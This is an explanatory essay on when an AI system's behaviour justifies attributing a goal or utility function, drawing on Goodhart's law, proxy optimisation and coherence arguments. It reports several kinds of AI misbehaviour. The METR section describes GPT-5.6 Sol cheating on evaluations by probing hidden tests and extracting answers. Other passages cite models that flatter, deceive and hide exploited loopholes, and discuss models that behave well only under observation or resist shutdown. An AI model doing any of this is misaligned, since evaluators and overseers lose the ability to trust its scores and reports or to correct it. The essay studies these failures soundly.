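# Goodhart's law, coherence and goal-directedness: when an AI system's behaviour justifies attributing a utility function

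## What are a behavioural regularity, a goal and a utility function?

To attribute a goal to a system is to explain its behaviour by an outcome that it acts to bring about. People do this with each other, and researchers now do it with AI systems, largely because knowing a system's goal would let them predict its behaviour in untested situations. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, represents goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. But a trained system can act as though it had a certain goal while it is being observed, then behave quite differently when conditions change. Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control, is a general warning of this kind.

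### A robot at the loading dock

Imagine a warehouse robot. On each run it collects a parcel from the shelves, and on every run that its engineers have watched it finishes at the loading dock, under an orange lamp. This is a behavioural regularity, meaning a pattern in what a system does across observed situations, with no claim about what produces it. At least three things could produce it:

- A fixed route. The robot replays a stored series of movements: twenty metres forward, left through the door, ten metres forward, stop.
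- A lamp habit. The robot turns towards any orange lamp it can see, drives at it and stops underneath.
- A delivery goal. The robot keeps track of where the dock is and picks movements that will get the parcel there.

In every observed run, the door was open, the lamp hung over the dock and the dock stayed in the same place, so the three explanations make the same predictions. More runs under these conditions would not help to distinguish them, so we need an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a situation to see which behaviour changes with it. Suppose the door has a window through which the lamp is visible, there is a longer route that avoids the door, and the robot has some way to find out where the dock is.

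| Explanation | Door locked, longer way open | Dock moved, lamp left behind | Lamp moved, dock left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | Stops at the door | Ends at the old spot | Ends at the dock |
| Lamp habit | Stops at the door, facing the lamp | Ends at the old spot | Ends under the lamp |
| Delivery goal | Takes the longer way | Ends at the new dock | Ends at the dock |

Some interventions don't distinguish the lamp habit from the delivery goal. If the engineers move the dock and the lamp moves with it, either one would lead the robot to the same place. Failures are also hard to interpret. A robot that stops at the locked door may have no delivery goal, or it may have one and be unable to work out the detour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with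 judging AI agents by their behaviour, since consistent failure may come from limited capability.

Psychologists who study animals have long worked with a similar distinction. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less valuable or cut the link between lever and food, and watch whether the rat keeps pressing when no food comes. They call the pressing goal-directed if it soon stops and a habit if it persists. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, one can safely apply these labels only after the test. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions are mistaken for habits when the experimenter has not properly reduced the outcome's value.

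Real AI systems can combine pursuit of a goal with a behavioural regularity that doesn't serve it. Arghal and colleagues placed a language model (a network trained on text, here OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B) in a small grid world, where it chose moves one at a time towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way and a key opened it, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off an optimal path went towards the key. "It fetches the key in order to open the door" therefore fits the first grid perfectly but doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. It does explain most of it, since over 97% of the model's moves in the doorless grid were optimal and the key had only a small effect on behaviour that otherwise tracked the goal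 square.

### Policy, reward, preference, utility

A policy is a rule for what a system does, or with what probability, in every situation, including those that never come up. The fixed route, the lamp habit and the delivery goal correspond to three different policies that produce the same behaviour on the observed runs. A reward is a number that a training process uses to reinforce behaviour. The engineers might give the robot 1 point whenever a parcel reaches the dock and 0 otherwise, but the trained robot need not pursue those points.

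A preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on preferences, which decision theorists call axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, the agent ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. (If both hold, it is indifferent.)
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.

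Transitivity rules out cycles. If a robot strictly preferred the dock to the shelf, the shelf to the floor and the floor to the dock, the dock's utility would have to be larger than itself. What completeness requires depends on how we define a preference. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, any agent that always has to choose something has complete preferences. An AI system that must always output an answer will therefore look complete on this definition, whatever is going on inside it. Most philosophers, however, take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, and an agent may have no judgement about some pairs.

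For a finite set of options, a utility function that reproduces the ranking exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of its numbers has meaning. Choices under risk also depend on how far apart the options are, which is usually measured with gambles. Suppose a parcel can reach the dock, go back on the shelf, or break, and let the dock have utility 1 and breakage utility 0. If the robot is indifferent between returning the parcel to the shelf for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the dock and a 1/4 chance of breakage, then the shelf has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

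The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

Suppose the robot can take a fast lane or a slow lane. The fast lane gives it an 80% chance of reaching the dock and a 20% chance of breaking the parcel. The slow lane gives it a 60% chance of reaching the dock in time and a 40% chance of having to put the parcel back on the shelf. The fast lane scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the slow lane scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility, so it takes the slow lane.

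The scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 changes the scores to 4.2 and 4.6, with the slow lane still ahead. But the relative spacing between outcomes can change the choice. If the shelf were worth only 0.1, the three outcomes would keep the same ranking, yet the slow lane would score 0.64 and lose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added further axioms about gambles and derived from them a utility function in which this spacing matters. Whether capable AI systems must satisfy those axioms is a separate dispute.

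### Why nobody writes the goal in

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The robot's network might take in a camera image and output a probability for each possible movement. The weights start out random, so the robot moves aimlessly at first. A program computes the reward for what the robot did, and a training algorithm then shifts each weight slightly to make the better-rewarded movements more probable. After enough repetitions, the robot ends up at the dock. Language models get their weights in a similar way, first by practising predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, and then usually through further training on example answers and rewards. In either case, people write the reward rule and the training algorithm and choose the training situations, but they do not write the weights, and no individual weight states the goal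 of delivering parcels. If the lamp hung over the dock throughout training, the lamp habit led to the same reward as the delivery goal would have, so the reward alone could not favour one over the other.

Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, commonly call the reward signal the goal, but this convention describes the problem the engineers have set. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo distinguishes an agent's design objectives, which are what someone (or evolution) selected it to do well at, from the goals the agent itself has. Insects build complex societies by instinct without understanding what the instincts are for. Ngo thinks the same is probably true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two systems that learned to play video games at a high level. A trading program could likewise amass great wealth without having that as a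 goal.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by taking what he calls the intentional stance, and that no further fact is needed. On this view, the robot can have a goal even if the goal is not written down anywhere. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and what desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Dennett contrasts this with predicting a system's behaviour from its physical make-up or from what its makers designed it to do.

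The view applies even to a device as simple as a thermostat, which turns off the boiler as soon as it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants". Dennett accepts this, but says the thermostat's beliefs have so little content that they are hardly about temperature, since the same device connected to a water tank would regulate the water level. A system with many senses and many ways of acting is much harder to move to a new task like this, because it would register the change and adjust. Dennett rules out a lectern that "desires" to stay where it is, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to fit.

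In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett thinks that we should not attribute a goal to a thermostat, any more than to a lectern. The thermostat's switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and this one mechanism explains everything it does without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes when attributing a goal is justified. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. It is hard to believe that any single physiological mechanism unites just those behaviours, but the goal of getting food does. This criterion also gives sensible results for the warehouse robot. If "steer at the lamp" covers everything the robot does, then attributing the goal of delivery adds nothing to the explanation. The goal is justified if the robot goes round locked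 doors, follows the dock to a new wall and ignores stray lamps, because delivery is what these behaviours have in common.

Many readers have objected that Dennett makes goals depend on the observer. An engineer can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict us without it too, by calculating a stockbroker's finger movements from the physics of individual particles. This seems to imply that we would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it then succeeds is an objective matter. Martians who saw only the particles would miss a pattern that is real whether or not anybody needs it, which is that countless different finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares and had the same effect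 on the market.

The reply seems right, but it allows ties. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations may predict a person about equally well, with no fact about which is correct. He regards this as negligible in practice for humans, because their behaviour is so rich that few interpretations fit it. But for a robot that has only worked in one unchanging warehouse, ties are normal. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies Dennett's position to AI safety and recommends asking how much sense it makes, given the available information, to treat a system as an agent, instead of asking whether it "is" one.

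### Behavioural and cognitive accounts

On Dennett's behavioural account, whether a system has a goal depends on what it does, or would do, across situations. Expected utility theory is also a behavioural account when it is used to describe a system from the outside. On a cognitive account, having a goal depends on the computation inside the system. Ngo favours a cognitive account and raises three objections to the behavioural ones. First, utility functions are so flexible that practically any behaviour maximises one. Second, Dennett's intentional stance works only if we already know roughly which goals to expect, and while we have a familiar list for people (survival, food, comfort and so on), we have none for a network with a trillion weights. Third, neither approach deals well with a system that tries to do something but does it badly.

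Arghal and colleagues add deception to this list. A system whose goals differ from its developers' could behave as they wish, or deliberately fail a test, whenever this served its own goals. Its behaviour under observation would then be poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

Cognitive accounts have their own trouble, which is to say what to look for. Ngo discusses a definition by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, on which an optimiser is a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. But it is far from clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and humans surely have goals. Ngo's alternative is a list of six abilities, each a matter of degree:

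- self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
- planning: considering many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism: choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: sensitivity to effects that are distant or far in the future
- coherence: internal unity behind the plan it judges best
- flexibility: adapting the plan as circumstances change

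A calculator probably has none of these. A satnav has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. The list is useful partly because it shows how little a single test establishes. A robot that finds its way round a locked door has shown flexibility and perhaps some planning, but it might still have no concept of itself or of next week.

The two kinds of account differ less in practice than in theory. Dennett expects that anything as versatile as a person must have internal states that work as representations, though he treats how closely they mirror the beliefs we attribute as an open empirical question. The accounts mainly disagree about systems whose behaviour fits a goal in every situation anyone could arrange, but in which no internal state corresponds to that goal. A strict behaviourist would say that such a system has the goal, while Ngo would want to look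 further.

### Regular, coherent, goal-directed

Writers on AI often conflate the claims that a system's behaviour is regular, that its choices are coherent, and that it is goal-directed. These claims need different evidence. Repeated observation is enough to show regularity. Preference coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one ranking or one utility function, without cycles or contradictions, so checking it means comparing choices with one another. (Ngo uses "coherence" to mean a unity of internal purpose.) Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome and adapts when the route to it changes, so one test is to block the usual route, for example by locking a door, and see whether the system finds another.

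A system can be coherent without being goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that history above all others. If the fixed-route robot's utility function assigns 1 to performing its stored movements and 0 to anything else, the robot maximises utility perfectly even while it stands facing a locked door. AI Impacts does think that systems that become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed too, because they waste less effort working against themselves, but no theorem establishes this tendency.

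A system can also be goal-directed without being fully coherent. Suppose the dock has three bays, and the robot prefers bay A to bay B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function over the bays fits those preferences. The robot may still be very good at getting a parcel to whichever bay it currently favours, even when the engineers put obstacles in its way. If they keep offering it the bay it prefers to the one it has just reached, it will carry the same parcel from bay to bay indefinitely.

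## Why do observed regularities fail once they are relied on for control?

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in their economies to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways (cash alone, or cash plus various kinds of bank deposit), and each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash would have weakened some of them anyway, but the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person recollection by the British economist Charles Goodhart, published on a blog without a byline.

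The Bank of England had a similar experience with its money-demand equations. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, recalls that an earlier Bank paper had judged them accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". By 1974 some of them had suddenly shifted.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand remark and based it on limited observations. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's version is more relevant to attributing goals because it applies to regularities in general. For example, "The robot always finishes at the dock" is an observed regularity, and engineers rely on it for control when they rearrange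 the warehouse and expect the robot to still finish there.

### The Lucas critique

Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists at the time forecast the effects of new policies with equations estimated from past data. Lucas pointed out that these equations summarise the best decisions people could make under the old policies. If the policy changes, the best decisions change too, and the equations stop holding.

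The standard example is the Phillips curve, the past tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. A government might rely on this pattern and accept higher inflation to create jobs. But once workers and firms expect that inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

Lucas and his followers tried to avoid this problem by building models from "deep parameters", meaning people's tastes and the available technology and resources. If these stay fixed when policy changes, an economist can use them to predict what people will do under the new policy. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it amazing that anyone considers such models immune to the critique. Some doubt is justified, because a parameter labelled a preference may still change when policy does.

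Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show how knowing the fixed part can help correct a prediction. In their model, a statistician fits a formula to honest past data, for example to predict how reliably people repay loans, and then publishes it. Future applicants can alter their data at some cost, and each chooses the alteration that maximises their predicted score minus that cost. Suppose the formula multiplies a certain feature by 2, and altering that feature by a costs 2a². The applicant's net gain, 2a − 2a², is largest at a = 0.5, where the alteration raises the score by 1 and costs 0.5. Every applicant makes this alteration, so the formula now overrates everyone by 1.

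The statistician can fix this by subtracting 1 from every score. The past data alone would not have revealed the correction, because nobody had a reason to cheat when the statistician's predecessors collected them. The statistician can calculate it only because the model takes for granted what applicants want and what alterations cost them. (The applicants, meanwhile, keep paying for alterations that no longer get them ahead, since anyone who stopped would come out 1 too low.)

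Hennessy and Goodhart write about people who respond to prediction formulas. Their argument can naturally be extended, though they don't do so themselves, to AI systems: attributing a utility function to a system means claiming to have found the part of it that stays fixed while its behaviour changes. For example, someone who says that a warehouse robot wants parcels at the dock should be able to predict the new route it will take when the dock moves. If they have to rewrite the utility function after every change to the warehouse, it was only a summary of past behaviour.

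### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause such failures and often occur together. In each case, somebody cares about a goal that they can't measure directly, so they use a measurable proxy in its place.

Suppose developers train 100 versions of a chat model and release the one that scores highest on a safety test, which measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests. They use the score as a proxy for how well the model will judge danger when the public uses it. Some versions score well because their judgement is good and others because the test happens to suit them, and the winner has probably benefited from both. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart.

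In their simple model of it, the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise. Suppose that both are measured relative to the average version and have the same distribution. If a version scores 4, its true value and noise add up to 4, so each has an expected value of 2. The developers should therefore expect half of the version's lead to vanish in use, and more of it if the tests are noisier. If both quantities follow a bell curve and the noise has three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 corresponds to an expected true value of only 1.

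Choosing among more versions widens the gap between score and true value. If true value and measurement error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best-scoring of 10 versions has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true value of about 1.1. For the best of 1,000, these rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The developers still benefit from choosing among more versions, but by half as much as the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

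This gap can arise without an agent, since a short script that generates random answers, scores them and keeps the best one would produce it. Doing well on a measure but badly on what it stood for is therefore not by itself evidence that a system was pursuing the measure. The same effect may explain part of what Goodhart saw in 1975, although he does not suggest it. Banks that chose the money measure with the most stable record would have been choosing partly for luck, and should have expected that measure to become less stable.

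Now suppose the developers keep pushing for higher scores and arrive at a model that refuses every request. It gets full marks on the dangerous requests without judging any of them. Among the ordinary models the developers had seen before, a higher score went with better judgement, but this relationship doesn't hold at the top of the scale. This is extremal Goodhart, in which selection alone is again enough to reach a region where the old relationship fails. It can fail because people fitted too simple a formula to a narrow range of data, or because the world works differently outside that range. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

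Developers can also act on the score directly. If they train the model on the test questions until it refuses them all, they change the score without improving the judgement that used to produce it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, and one of their examples is a teacher who alters the grades. It can happen even when the original situation was perfectly understood. An engineer with a correct model of the wind might build so many windmills that the wind slows down and the model no longer applies. The warehouse engineers use this effect deliberately when they move the lamp away from the dock to break the correlation between the two.

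Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. The chat model could be such an agent if it had goals that differed from its developers', recognised the safety test, and refused dangerous requests only during the test. But this explanation assumes that the model has a goal, which is often what is in dispute. The other three mechanisms can explain a failure without that assumption, so anyone who blames the model's goals should have some reason for ruling out those mechanisms.

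### Coherent pursuit of the wrong objective

A poor proxy may do little harm as long as nobody pursues it very far. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled what happens when somebody does. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* sets out and criticises their model. In their model, the world has several valuable features and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy leaves out at least one.

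Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when a process converges on the maximum of the proxy, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy. Putting those resources into a feature that the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

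Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is happiness alone. Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each. That uses up only 16 of the 20 units of resources, so there is some slack. A system that maximises happiness could take the following path:

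| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step is an improvement because it uses only the spare resources. Each later step reduces beauty by a full unit and adds less happiness than the step before.

This suggests why the failure is severe when a system coherently maximises the wrong objective. A system with cyclical preferences, or with only a habit of increasing happiness, might stop halfway or reverse course, but the maximiser will give up the last unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. Neth similarly concludes that if we learned that an AI system obeyed the axioms of decision theory, we would know that it maximised some utility function, but it might still kill everyone.

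Optimising a proxy does not always cause harm in this model. If the world starts with 2 units of each feature, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm can become arbitrarily large, but Neth points out that this theorem applies only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and that its assumptions exclude any utility function with a lower limit. Neth proposes a weaker condition, which is that some omitted feature is so important that the world would be worse than it is today if that feature fell to its minimum, whatever else improved. This seems plausible for many things that people value. Even so, the result covers only where the process ends, not how soon the decline begins.

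Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) found curves of this rise-and-fall shape in a more realistic setting. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model is only a proxy for those preferences, so a language model can be optimised too hard against it. Coste and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by combining several reward models, although Neth notes that all the proxies can still miss the same thing. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggested stopping the optimisation early. Neth also cites studies from 2024 and 2025 of newer forms of the problem, in which language models became flattering and deceptive because users liked it, or exploited loopholes in coding tasks and concealed it.

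### Does optimisation need a limit?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They begin with two gaps between what developers want and the model they get. First, training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because networks are finite, the training data are only a sample, and the training algorithm does not reach the best possible weights. Second, the objective is only a proxy for what developers want.

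Whether strong optimisation remains useful seems to depend mainly on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values, where the error is the difference between the proxy and the true value. If extreme true values are more common, the models with the highest scores will mostly be good ones, and further optimisation remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Suppose a scoring program has a glitch that gives an enormous score to one answer in a million, regardless of quality. The highest-scoring of ten answers is probably good, but the highest-scoring of a billion almost certainly got its score from the glitch, so on average it is no better than an answer picked at random. In the worst case that Maier and colleagues describe, further optimisation makes the expected true value fall without limit.

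Maier and colleagues think that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy ignores. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't calculate in advance where optimisation will turn harmful. The researchers conclude that developers should stop training early, to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of their models.

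This is a good argument for caution, but a weaker one for any particular limit. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results hold for specific families of probability distributions, and nobody has shown that the errors of trained models belong to one of the harmful families. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, treats causality as a central question in formalising the law, so the relative frequency of extreme values may not be the only factor. Also, if developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, they can't tell whether a proposed limit lies before or after it.

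Neth considers optimising until things start to get worse and then stopping, which doesn't require anyone to know the breaking point in advance. However, people would have to notice the decline, which is difficult if the harm is delayed or hard to measure, and the system would have to let them switch it off. Maier and colleagues expect capable systems to resist correction, in which case waiting for signs of harm could be fatal. But this expectation assumes that optimisation tends to produce agents that try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which Goodhart's law does not imply.

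### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A measure can become less reliable even when the people using it know all this. The research organisation METR tracks the progress of AI agents with a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an agent can complete half of the time.

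In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model planted code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on how METR scores these attempts:

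| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Data on long tasks were already limited. When METR (2026) introduced this version of the test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

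All three figures come from the same model on the same tasks, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Passing the tests used to be a good sign that an agent could do the work, but for this model it often wasn't. METR had to use other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model either. Whether cheating shows that a model wants high scores is a separate question.

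METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. This is Goodhart's law again, with detected cheating as the measure. A low rate of it is good news only if training has not taught models to hide it. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

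### Is there a true utility function to miss?

Most of these arguments compare a proxy with a true goal. Charlie Steiner, who works on how AI systems could learn human values, objects that there may be no true goal. People don't have a utility function written in their heads. To say what someone values, we have to decide which physical system counts as the person, which circumstances to consider, and what to do when they say different things at different times. Several reasonable ways of making these decisions would lead to different values, and none is uniquely correct. Steiner also thinks that comparing a proxy with a true goal is unhelpful for designing AI, because if success means matching the one true utility function and there isn't one, every design fails by definition.

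Maier and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function, and cite experiments in which people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Yet their mathematical argument is about the correlation between a proxy and such a function.

One possible reply is that assuming a well-defined goal is generous to the optimiser. If pursuing a proxy is dangerous even when there is such a goal, it will hardly be safe when there isn't. This defends the warning but doesn't explain what counts as failure without a well-defined goal. Neth's weaker condition for harm is more useful, because it requires only a ranking, possibly with gaps, rather than a complete utility function. The ranking must place the present state of the world above any state in which some omitted feature is at its minimum. People who disagree about a great deal could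 still agree on that. The objection doesn't affect Goodhart's original sentence, which describes only the collapse of a regularity and doesn't refer to a true goal.

Steiner's point applies to trained networks as well as to people. Anyone who infers a network's utility function has to decide whether the system is the weights alone or includes its instructions and tools, and which of its outputs to treat as mistakes. If different decisions lead to different utility functions that predict its behaviour equally well, anyone looking for the part that stays fixed may find several candidates, or none.

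## Must a capable system behave as if it maximised a utility function?

Several utility functions may fit a trained network equally well, but some writers on AI safety think that at least one must fit any sufficiently capable system. They reason that a system whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes waste money, time or other things it values, and that training or the system's own reflection would correct this fault in a capable system. If they are right, we know something about how very advanced AI will behave before anybody has built it. Their argument relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

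### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. Two of the four axioms are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes. The other two, for any lotteries X, Y and Z, are:

- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then it also strictly prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for every p between 0 and 1.
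- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Independence means that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. A warehouse robot violates continuity if it prefers delivering a parcel to returning it to the shelf, but would not accept any risk of breaking the parcel, however small, in order to deliver it.

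Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function represents them, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another whenever its expected utility is higher. Take the robot choosing between a fast and a slow lane. It values the shelf the same as a 0.75 chance of the dock and a 0.25 chance of breakage, and the slow lane gives it a 0.6 chance of the dock and a 0.4 chance of the shelf. Independence lets us replace the shelf with the equivalent gamble, so the slow lane is worth the same to the robot as a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 chance of the dock and a 0.1 chance of breakage. The fast lane offers only a 0.8 chance of the dock, so the robot prefers the slow one. If the dock has utility 1 and breakage has utility 0, the lanes' expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The general proof applies the same method to every lottery. Continuity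 guarantees that each outcome has an equivalent gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the other axioms let us substitute these gambles and compare the results.

The utility function need not exist anywhere inside the agent. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a real system satisfies the axioms. Money-pump arguments are supposed to provide that reason.

### Losing three euros

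A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, and would pay one euro for each of these improvements. It starts with A and ten euros. A trader offers it C for A and one euro, then B for C and one euro, then A for B and one euro. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A and seven euros, and it would accept the same trades again.

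This works only on an agent that judges each offer without considering later ones. Suppose the agent knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the series. It can predict that it would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave it with A. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second offer and keeps C. It has paid one euro for something it prefers to what it had at the start. In a 2022 book on money pumps, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore looks for pumps that work even on agents who know in advance every trade they will face.

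Violations of independence can also cost money. Many people prefer a certain €3,000 to an 80% chance of €4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of €4,000 to a 25% chance of €3,000. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into both options, so these preferences violate independence. Suppose someone with these preferences holds a ticket with a 25% chance of €3,000. For one euro, a trader offers to replace it with a 25% chance of entering a second draw, which pays €4,000 with probability 80%. The holder accepts because this gives a 20% chance of €4,000 overall. If the holder reaches the second draw, the trader offers a certain €3,000 in its place for another euro, and the holder accepts again. The holder ends up with the original 25% chance of €3,000, but has paid one euro if they miss the second draw and two if they reach it. Here too, an agent that foresaw the second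 offer would have declined the first.

### The case for expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) concluded from examples like these that we can always represent a system's preferences with expected utility unless the system has "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources without benefit. He expected advanced AI systems to get rid of these vulnerabilities.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an Arbital essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with the question of why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics. Yudkowsky answers that many different theorems support the same mathematical structure, expected utility, and he thinks no rival has comparable support. He argues that if we can't describe an agent's behaviour with probabilities and utilities, the agent must be defeating its own purposes somewhere, by running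 in circles or giving up things it says it wants.

Decision theorists say that one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In these terms, the argument is:

- An agent that we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
- Therefore, we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

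People who accept this conclusion often predict that such systems will acquire resources and resist being switched off. Some of them make the weaker claim that advanced systems will be coherent enough in practice that operators can't rely on incoherence when trying to shut them down.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the first premise is false, and that anyone can see this by looking up the theorems. None of the theorems that AI safety writers usually cite as "coherence theorems" establishes that premise.

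| Result | What it establishes | What the premise would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms fit an expected utility function | A link between violating an axiom and losing something |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, with the agent's probabilities also derived from its preferences | The same link |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation of preferences that satisfy certain axioms | The same link |
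| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief, or its way of updating them, break the rules of probability | A constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | A constraint on preferences, and a link to loss |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive in the first place |

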